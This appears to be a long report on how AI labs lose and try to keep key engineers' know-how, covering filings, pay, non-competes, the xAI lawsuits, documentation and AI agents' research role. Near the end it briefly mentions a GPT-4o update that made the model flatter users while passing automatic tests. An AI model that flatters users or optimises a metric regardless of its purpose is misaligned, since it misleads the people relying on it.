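SEC staff review a registration statement before the shares go on sale and send the company comments, which often lead to changes. SpaceX's first set, received on 24 April, contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 and a maximum of 45 in a sample of 50 recent offerings (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026, *Post-mortem*). Other large, complicated companies have received about as many or more. The crypto exchange Coinbase had 55 in 2020, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba had 86 in 2014. SpaceX went through four rounds of comments, which is normal.

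SOC had said it was waiting for these letters to see whether the SEC had asked about impairment. The SEC published them on 13 July, a month after the listing. Usvyatsky and McKenna pick out comments on user numbers, risk factors, shareholders' rights, the useful lives of equipment, tax, revenue and the amount of detail about the AI segment. They also discuss SpaceX's agreement to supply computing power to Anthropic. Neither departures nor impairment is among these topics. A comment about risk factors could have touched on staff, so this list doesn't rule out a question about departures, but they don't seem to have been a main concern.

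A comparison of SpaceX's drafts suggests the same thing. National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) compares the confidential draft from March with the public version of 20 May. It describes revisions to the risk factors, tax accounting and account of shareholders' legal rights, but mentions no change concerning personnel. The last founders had left by the day of the first draft, so SpaceX had more than seven weeks to add their departures.

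Both analyses mention the useful lives of equipment. A company has to estimate how many years its AI chips will remain useful and spread their cost over that period. If it shortens that estimate, its profits fall and investors can see why. No rule requires a similar estimate for the know-how of the people who keep the chips working, though that know-how also goes out of date and can be lost much more suddenly.

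Outsiders can also learn what managers knew about a departure through lawsuits, because shareholders who sue can demand internal documents. National Law Review notes that SpaceX's public S-1 said more than the draft about arbitration and other restrictions on shareholders' right to sue. Those restrictions could make a court less likely to examine how the company chose its wording.

### Founders and votes at Anthropic

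Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, describes the founders' power much more precisely than their knowledge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the company's listed risks include Dario Amodei's reputation. This is a warning about an individual, which is more than SpaceX gave about xAI's founders. But a risk to reputation is different from a risk of losing know-how, because a little-known engineer who understood the training system could leave without affecting anyone's reputation.

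The terms on control are precise. Anthropic will issue a single Class F share to the Founder LLC, a company its co-founders set up. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no right to profits. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a separate class of stock and has the power to elect most of the board. Employees other than the co-founders get another class, with votes on a few specific matters.

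Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads these terms to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. On this reading, the trust will take charge once enough founders have left. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the founders can also name successors in ranked order and keep the names confidential.

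Anthropic has planned in detail for what happens to a founder's vote, but a founder's research taste can't pass to a successor on the day the founder leaves, as a vote can. It isn't the trustees' role to supply that taste. Anthropic describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, though Mowshowitz thinks the trust is better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety.

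An engineer can have technical know-how without control of the company, as Ben Mann's case shows. He helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI, has been part of Anthropic since its founding in January 2021 and co-leads its experimental arm. He meets the definition of an early core contributor, but he isn't among the seven founders who control the Class F share, as Dina reports. According to a footnote on page 248 of the S-1, Mann is "often referred to as a co-founder" but is neither a member of the Founder LLC nor a "Continuing Founder". A spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard that his role hadn't changed and that it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

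A count of Anthropic's early technical leaders based on the S-1 would miss at least one who is still at the company. The list also includes people whose main work isn't training models, such as Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

Once Anthropic is listed, it will have to report quickly if either of the Amodeis leaves, since both are directors and senior officers. This requirement covers technical co-founders such as Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan only if they are also directors or among the executives whose pay the company reports. Investors might still learn of their exits from changes to the Founder LLC. Those changes would show what had happened to the votes, but not how well anyone else understood the founder's work.

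OpenAI isn't known to have published a registration statement by early December 2026, although Bloomberg Government described it in June as preparing to list. Companies can first submit a draft confidentially, as SpaceX did, but must publish it at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors. When OpenAI publishes its statement, Item 401(c) won't require it to discuss Ilya Sutskever, Alec Radford or the others who left in 2024, because they no longer work there.

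### Why the wording stays vague

Tighter disclosure rules would partly help. The SEC could, for instance, require companies to report when significant employees leave, as well as who they are. But companies would still have strong reasons to disclose as little as possible.

Company filings are vague about key engineers partly for legal reasons, since a specific statement can turn out to be wrong or go out of date. If a lab discloses that twelve engineers maintain its training system and five of them resign, its lawyers have to decide whether to issue a correction. They would not face that decision if the lab had written only that it depends on skilled engineers.

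Vague warnings still carry some legal risk. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Alphabet over a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A cautious company therefore writes that something has happened before and may happen again, without saying when, how often or how badly. SpaceX's passage on staff follows this pattern with the phrase "have in the past lost and may in the future lose". This wording protects the company against the charge of hiding departures but gives investors very little information about them.

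Managers may also not know what they have lost. Securities law can require a company to disclose what it knows, including trends its managers foresee, but not a dependence that nobody has noticed. The staff who once made Fogbank never knew that their process relied on an impurity, so no disclosure rule could have made them report it. Similarly, a lab may learn how important an engineer was only when a training run fails after the engineer has left. Nobody outside a lab could count such engineers, although SOC could count xAI's missing founders.

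The hardest problem is that describing valuable knowledge can give it away. If a lab explained that only one team knew how to stabilise a certain kind of training run, and why the method mattered, competitors would learn what to work on. Even a list of names would help them, because identifying an engineer under Item 401(c) as a significant contributor to a lab's models shows rivals whom to recruit.

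Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for a study of how quickly its models were improving. In November 2026, before METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own work. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, but readers didn't get much of what they would need to check this. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would be useful to rivals without seeing it.

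A company selling shares has less freedom to withhold information. The SEC lets it black out confidential, immaterial parts of a contract attached to a filing, but the company can't omit a required, material fact from the prospectus just because a competitor could use it. A lab therefore has an incentive to decide that an awkward fact isn't material, or to describe it too broadly to be useful to anyone, including investors.

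METR's role suggests a partial solution. An independent reviewer could examine a lab's critical systems in confidence and publish only a count, for example that three of its twenty most important systems depend on a single person. An investor could compare that number from year to year. Competitors probably suspect already that hiring one person might hurt the lab, and the count wouldn't reveal whom to hire or what that person knows.

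## Pay, contracts and records as ways to keep knowledge

When a lab finds that a critical system depends on one engineer, it can try to keep that engineer or have other people learn the system. Nearly all the spending visible to outsiders goes toward keeping the engineer.

### Vesting and retention grants

AI labs pay senior engineers largely in shares that vest, so employees come to own them gradually and lose the rest if they leave. A common schedule lasts four years, and nothing vests in the first twelve months. Suppose an engineer receives $4.8 million of shares on these terms. If she resigns after eleven months, she gets none of them. If she stays one more month, she owns $1.2 million of them, and after that she gains $100,000 a month. If she resigns at the end of the second year, she gives up the remaining $2.4 million.

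Employees give up less by resigning as their vesting schedule runs out, so companies add retention grants, which are new awards with their own schedules. The Verge reported that in August 2025 OpenAI promised special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, paid quarterly for two years.

A rival can offset vesting by paying engineers for the shares they would lose, and $2.4 million is a small sum to a company that spends billions on chips. Vesting is also weakest when a lab is in trouble. If the lab falls behind and its shares lose half their value, resigning costs the engineer half as much. Competition for recruits has also loosened vesting schedules. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI dropped the initial waiting period before new employees' shares begin to vest in December 2025.

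Large individual grants can cause resentment among colleagues. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic wouldn't match Meta's offers to particular employees, because it would be unfair to pay one person many times more than an equally good colleague whom Meta hadn't approached. Such grants also reward people for being hard to replace, so an engineer who documents everything and trains a deputy has a weaker claim to the next grant.

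### How long two expensive hires stayed

Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license technology from Character.AI, the start-up that Noam Shazeer had co-founded, and he returned to Google that August as part of the deal. Huxiu's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, treats the payment as the price of getting him back. He announced his move to OpenAI on 18 June 2026, a little over 22 months after his return.

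That works out at about $120 million a month, but Google paid less than that for his time. The money also bought out Character.AI's investors, and about 30 of the company's employees moved to Google.

In the statement that Moyo quotes, Shazeer called leaving "a difficult decision" but gave no reason. Huxiu blames Google's slow approvals. In 2021 Shazeer couldn't get permission to release the chatbot Meena, and after his return, new conversational products still needed reviews by several departments, which could take months. If he left because of slow approvals, a bigger retention grant wouldn't have solved the problem.

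Meta made the best-known offers of 2025. Sam Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers that large, and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus.

In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a package that could reach $1.5 billion over at least six years if bonuses and Meta's share price did exceptionally well. Meta called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta in October on terms that neither side has published.

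| Hire | Joined | Departure became public | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer, Google | August 2024 | 18 June 2026 | About 22 months |
| Andrew Tulloch, Meta | October 2025 | 9 September 2026 | About 11 months |

Albergotti writes that Tulloch was known as one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry and that it is unclear exactly why he left. If his package resembled the reported one and vested evenly over six years, he would have given up about 85% of it.

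These two cases are weak evidence of how well high pay works in general. Both became news because the person left, and no lab publishes how long its other highly paid recruits have stayed. Google and Meta also benefited from the hires, since Shazeer helped lead Gemini and Tulloch stayed until Meta had launched its Muse models. The payments seem to have bought a year or two of work, which is useful if the lab uses that time to teach others what the recruit knows.

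### What a stock-market listing changes

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees of a lab that is about to go public have a reason to stay until they can sell theirs. Outsiders have a reason to join before the share price rises, and DeepMind staff told Nolan that this was one cause of the recent departures.

After a company goes public, employees usually have to wait about six months before selling their shares. Anyone with a large vested holding can then afford to leave. Unvested shares still give them a reason to stay, but probably a weaker one once they are rich.

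In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that went public with others that filed to do so but withdrew. Healthier companies might be more likely to go through with it, so he used stock market swings just after each filing, which affected the decision but had little to do with the company's own research. Companies that went public lost skilled inventors, and the patents of those who stayed became less influential. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology.

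AI labs may change less when they go public, because many employees can already sell some shares in private sales. OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. Such sales can also make it easier for employees to leave. In a lawsuit, xAI alleges that Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, quit three days after selling about $7 million of shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

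### Buying a team through a licence

Google's agreement with Character.AI was a licence-and-hire deal. In such a deal, the start-up uses much of the money to pay its investors and staff, and keeps its name, customers and remaining employees.

The buyer gets people who already know how to work together, an advantage that helped Groysberg's analysts keep their performance after a move. The licence also lets the engineers go on using the code and documents they wrote at the start-up. If they had resigned and taken those files with them, the start-up could have sued.

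The company left behind can usually keep its product running, but it may not be able to build the next one. Character.AI kept about 100 of its 130 staff and a chatbot with millions of users. Within two months it had stopped training its own large language models and was relying on other developers' models. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that training leading models had become too expensive, so the loss of its researchers wasn't the only reason.

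In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf within days. About three weeks later it laid off 30 of the Windsurf employees and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so. Cognition evidently valued Windsurf's product and customers more than the remaining staff's knowledge.

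Companies have used these deals partly to avoid the delay of a merger review, but regulators may still review them. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that a team and its know-how could count as a business under merger law, though it then cleared the deal. The people hired can also leave later, as Shazeer did when he left Google for the second time.

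### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars employees from joining or starting a competitor for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so many of their engineers can join a rival as soon as they resign.

Google DeepMind is based in London, where employers can enforce a non-compete if they can show that it is reasonable. They can also put people on garden leave, where they are paid through their notice period but do no work. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, DeepMind has used non-competes to keep staff from joining rivals for months, especially people on key projects such as Gemini. Some senior researchers face a year of garden leave, and one former employee complained to Business Insider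 that a year is "forever in AI".

The delay reduces what a rival gains. Rivals usually catch up within months, so after six months away a researcher's knowledge of a particular training recipe is partly out of date, though research taste lasts longer. But DeepMind loses the researcher's help as soon as the leave begins, while still paying their salary.

Non-competes make people less likely to change jobs. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed employers about 8% less often than inventors in comparable states. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow technical specialities, which many AI engineers also have.

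But such clauses may also put recruits off. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%, according to Zeki data reported by Nolan. New competitors in the region probably explain much of that fall, and nobody has measured how much DeepMind's contracts contributed.

Britain may restrict non-competes. In its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade asked for views on a complete ban, a ban below a certain salary and a limit on their length, such as three months. The Competition and Markets Authority supports reform. A ban for lower earners would leave DeepMind's senior researchers bound by their non-competes, but a three-month limit would let them join competitors much sooner, unless DeepMind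 relied on long notice periods instead.

The United States has no general federal ban on non-compete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted one in 2024, but a court in Texas struck it down before it took effect. The agency removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026, as its *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) records. It now plans to challenge individual clauses that it considers anticompetitive, according to Reed Smith's *FTC workshop signals continued aggressive scrutiny of non-compete agreements*.

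A bill introduced in Congress in October 2026 would ban non-competes only for workers below set income levels. Fox Business put the cutoff at $100,000 a year, according to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026). At that level, the bill would not affect most AI engineers, whose non-competes are still governed by state law.

### Trade secrets and the xAI lawsuits

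Without non-competes, labs in California rely on trade-secret law. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner can sue anyone who improperly acquires, discloses or uses the information.

xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025, after he had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking a California law on computer access, and fraud. xAI alleges that he copied its entire code base to a personal account. Li has denied wrongdoing.

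A judge barred Li from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its confidential material had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. The FBI was investigating him by February 2026, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*.

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well. It alleged that eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and that Li and another engineer had taken source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. On 15 June she dismissed the revised version with prejudice, so xAI can't file it again, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI's suit against Li was still open then.

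The revised case centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted to learn what he knew. Lin found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI encouraged him to reveal anything confidential. She said employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and warned that a ruling for xAI could expose them to lawsuits whenever they did. A rival can therefore learn a good deal about how an engineer thinks before making an offer.

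Other states may let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California doesn't, because that would amount to a non-compete, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Having a secret isn't enough to make someone liable in California either. xAI's early success against Li also made its case against OpenAI harder, because he never started work at OpenAI and so couldn't have used xAI's code there.

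Even a lab that gets further than xAI did would struggle to prove that a rival had used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden compares the problem with a 2019 case about self-driving cars. WeRide's former chief executive had started a competitor, which demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former WeRide employee's last day. An expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where the allegedly stolen code would need it. The judge ordered a preliminary injunction. A language model has no comparable hardware for outsiders to inspect, and every lab's models improve so often that a sudden improvement is weak evidence that a lab used a rival's secrets.

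Trade-secret law also requires the owner to identify the secret. xAI could list Grok's source code, the design of its computing clusters and its data-centre cooling methods. An exact, unpublished data mixture could qualify too, and an engineer who memorised it might not be free to use it elsewhere. But a lab can't list the ability to tell a harmless loss spike from a dangerous one, because that is part of the engineer's general skill.

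The law therefore protects explicit knowledge much better than tacit knowledge. It also does little for the lab's own projects, because a lab that wins in court gets back files it already had and is still without the engineer.

### Logs and post-mortems

Records are a cheaper way to keep knowledge than pay or lawsuits, provided that they include the reasons for decisions. A run log should give the time of each change, what the engineers saw, what they expected and which alternatives they rejected. For example, the useful note about the optimiser that Marin abandoned was that it probably needed more tuning.

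A post-mortem is a written account of a failure, usually with a timeline, the cause and the changes that should prevent a repeat. Google's engineers popularised a "blameless" version, which doesn't look for someone to punish, so people have less reason to hide mistakes. For training runs, wrong guesses about the cause are also worth recording, because a successor who sees the same training curve can then skip them.

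These documents take time to write, soon go out of date, and contain only what somebody thought to include. A lab can find some of the gaps by asking an engineer who has never met the author to restart an old run from the notes. Each question the engineer has to ask shows where the notes left something out.

Developers told Avelino and colleagues that documentation was the best protection against losing key people, but few studies have measured how much time it saves after a departure.

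### Second owners, rotation and handover

Code review, in which one developer checks another's changes before the project accepts them, spreads knowledge as a side effect. In *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices*, Rigby and Bird (2013) found that reviewing increased the number of files a developer knew by 66% to 150%, depending on the project. They assumed that developers knew every file they had reviewed, which probably overstates the increase.

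Projects can spread more knowledge through the same code reviews by choosing reviewers carefully. In *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*, Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020) tested this on the histories of five large projects. Their program normally suggested an expert reviewer, but for files that few people knew, it suggested someone who could learn them. In the simulation, this cut the number of files at risk from turnover by 28%, with almost no extra work for the main developers. Rigby and colleagues had earlier estimated a 15% reduction from choosing successors after people leave, though the two studies measured risk differently.

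Paired ownership goes further by making two engineers responsible for each critical system. Suppose a lab has 20 such systems and the second owner of each spends one day a week on it. That adds up to four full-time engineers, or $8 million a year if each costs $2 million. If a stalled training run leaves 100,000 chips idle at $2 an hour each, it wastes $4.8 million a day. Preventing two idle days a year would cover the cost of the second owners.

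Paired ownership fails when the second owner never does the difficult work. Rotation helps because people take turns running the system and dealing with its faults. Work slows while they learn, and some will make mistakes the usual owner would have avoided. A lab can check whether rotation has worked by having the usual owner take a week off without answering messages.

A handover period is the last chance to pass knowledge on. The successor would probably learn more by launching the next run while the departing engineer watches and explains what looks wrong than by reading a long document the engineer wrote. The laser builders Collins studied learned more from visits than from papers. Engineers in California can generally resign without notice, and many give only two weeks, which may pass without a serious fault.

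British notice periods are often longer, but DeepMind can't fully use the same months both to hand over an engineer's work and to keep their knowledge from rivals. An engineer on garden leave isn't working with the team, and one who is still working keeps learning things that a rival would want to know. A lab that cuts off someone's access on the day they resign makes theft harder but loses most of the handover.

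### Sharing knowledge and preventing leaks

Each additional person who understands a system makes the lab less likely to lose the knowledge completely, but makes it more likely that someone will take it to a rival. Suppose each person independently has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year.

| People who know the system | Chance that all of them leave | Chance that at least one leaves |
|---|---|---|
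| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Engineers often leave together, so the chance of losing everyone is higher than the table shows. The last column also overstates the risk of a leak, because not everyone who leaves joins a competitor.

Even so, sharing most of the knowledge that keeps training runs going with a second or third person is probably worth the risk. Losing it could stop a run, whereas a rival that gets it would often have worked out most of it within months anyway. A lab has more reason to limit access to an unpublished method that gives it a clear lead.

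Trade-secret law encourages labs to restrict access. To show that it had taken reasonable measures, xAI told the court that it limited Grok's code and its data-centre specifications to a small group and monitored unusual downloads. With a smaller group, fewer people can take over when a member leaves. But the law requires only reasonable measures, so a lab can share a system with several teams if it has confidentiality agreements and tracks who copies what.

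The Department for Business and Trade expects that some employers would respond to a ban on non-competes by restricting information sharing inside the company. It also cites a 2019 study that linked enforceable non-competes to 14% more training in new skills, presumably because employers worry less about training people for a competitor. On that evidence, a ban could make it easier for DeepMind's engineers to leave and make the company less willing to share their knowledge with colleagues.

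Writing knowledge down makes it easier to steal. Someone can copy a complete set of run logs to a personal account in minutes, which isn't possible with research taste. Controls on documents also don't stop every leak. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

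Secrecy can also drive researchers away. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind began losing ground in hiring at about the same time, and Zeki's researchers think the rules made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish. The timing is weak evidence, because DeepMind was also moving staff from open-ended science to Gemini, a change several of them disliked.

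## Whether AI systems can take over what people know

Run logs, handovers and second owners take time from the engineers a lab can least spare. AI agents could do much of this work. An agent can read a large code base quickly and answer a newcomer's questions about it. When an agent writes the code, the lab can also keep a searchable transcript of what the engineer asked for, which attempts failed and what worked.

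Transcripts keep the steps that seemed unimportant at the time, which an author might leave out of an ordinary document. Neither the laser builders nor the Fogbank staff knew which details mattered. If agents had dealt with the slowdown at the start of SmolLM3's training run, an engineer who met a similar slowdown two years later could search the transcripts and find both causes, the full storage system and the oversized index, even if everyone who had worked on the run had left.

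Programmers already use agents to understand existing code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In about 14% of them, people were planning a change or working out how an existing system worked.

An agent can explain a decision only if somebody left evidence of the reasons. If a newcomer asks why 10% of SmolLM3's data is code, an agent that has only the configuration file can report the number but has to guess the reason. The guess may sound convincing, and the newcomer can't check it. If the agent also had the team's test results, it could probably give the right answer. Agents should therefore help most with recent systems that have good logs or transcripts, and least with a lab's oldest systems, which its early engineers often built before such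 agents existed. Even a complete transcript leaves out the ideas an engineer rejected before typing anything.

### How much of the work AI already does

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code base in September 2026, according to the company's amended S-1. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average. Both figures appear in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an item on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude's share was over 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

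The amount of code that models write is a poor measure of how much know-how has moved to them from people. An engineer may spend a week deciding what to build, then have Claude write all of it in an afternoon. Anthropic had earlier reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still calculates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

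Anthropic has also tried to measure research work directly, and estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one step below full autonomy, and means that the AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises.

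By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

One weakness of this measure is that Claude graded its own contribution. Another is that the tasks came from written records. An engineer may save a month of computing by telling a colleague that a plan won't work, but that advice can't be in the sample unless someone writes it down. The measure probably misses some of the tacit knowledge that a lab would most like to keep, so the share of all research work that Claude leads may be lower than 26%.

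METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied scores for released and unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

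METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But its published report, which Anthropic redacted, gives no breakdown by stage of training, so readers can't tell whether AI helps choose experiments or mainly carries them out. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic had seen "signs of life".

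A doubling of progress would mean that AI speeds up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the study. Models improve partly through more training compute and partly through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods depends on the square root of each:

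progress on methods ∝ √(research work × compute for experiments)

With the same compute for experiments, doubling progress on methods therefore takes four times the research work, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much credit. A lab whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for research work and 0.45 for compute. If research work quadruples and compute stays the same, progress rises about 2.1-fold (4^0.55). If both quadruple, progress quadruples. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration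 below 50%.

These estimates are for people and AI working together, so they don't measure how well the AI would do after a particular person left. Faster progress can reduce the harm from a departure, because what the engineer knew about current systems goes out of date sooner. But it can also increase the harm. If the whole industry moves twice as fast, a lab that stalls for a month falls as far behind its rivals as it once would have in two months.

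### Whether a model can learn research taste

Research taste is the hardest thing to recover after someone leaves, so it is the most important test of whether AI can take over what people know. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

The researchers started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted them. After discarding weak questions and adding some of their own, the researchers had 45, and the model wrote three new proposals for each. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged the 135 new proposals. Four of the ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

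At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal over another, others shared that preference only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. The final test has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Estimated agreement between researchers on these pairs is 77%.

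The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. It was the only one to do clearly better than chance, though only narrowly. The lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the models and the researchers is harder to dismiss.

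Baig and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Scores on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 points when the researchers removed it. This second fault may be fairly easy to fix. Fable 5 already scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, and the researchers think future models could close the gap.

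One of their experiments is close to what a lab might try before an engineer leaves. They showed the models examples of researchers' past preferences to see whether the models could learn from them. This helped some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that learns from a departing engineer's decisions in this way might repeat the engineer's habits without the judgment behind them, and keep recommending a favourite method after the reasons for using it no longer applied.

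Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although they were among the best models at carrying out long tasks. Being good at such tasks evidently doesn't enable a model to predict which research will seem valuable to experts.

That is a reason to be careful with forecasts based on the 26% figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one such forecast, by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The forecast assumes that the remaining work will be no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over. If much of it depends on taste, progress could be slower.

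TASTE is a limited measure of what a lab loses because it tests agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, much less than a lab would spend before committing a large cluster of chips. Judging a safety proposal may also differ from judging a pretraining experiment. And since the experts agreed so little at first, some of what people call research taste may be personal preference, which a lab can lose without harm.

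Another test, *TastyBench*, tried to avoid relying on experts' opinions by asking models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. Frontier models did badly at this too, but the researchers suspect that citation speed is a poor measure of taste, since a paper can attract citations for reasons unrelated to how useful the project was.

### Problems with a measurable answer

AI agents should do better at research where a test shows whether an idea worked. Baig and colleagues point out that most efforts to automate research so far have focused on fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering.

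An agent that can measure its results doesn't need to know in advance which idea is best. It can try many ideas, keep those that improve the score and build on them. Research taste is valuable because it saves time and compute on tests, so it matters less when tests need little of either.

A lab can test a faster piece of training code in minutes and compare many data mixtures on small models. If an engineer who was good at such choices leaves, agents may be able to make up for the loss by running more experiments. They can't do the same with a full-size run that takes months, or with ideas whose small-scale results may not hold at full size. Marin, for example, left out QK-Norm because its trial runs were stable, but that stability did not hold at full size. Someone also has to choose how to measure success. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did well on OpenAI's automatic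 tests, so an agent trying to raise those scores would have had no reason to stop.

### The people who direct and check the agents

If agents do most of the work, a lab needs fewer people for each system, and the people who remain may be harder to replace. Suppose a lab goes from twenty engineers who each look after one system to two who each look after ten with the help of agents. A single resignation then leaves ten systems without their expert instead of one. The agents' transcripts should make the work easier to take over, but the remaining engineer has to learn ten systems at once while still running the other ten.

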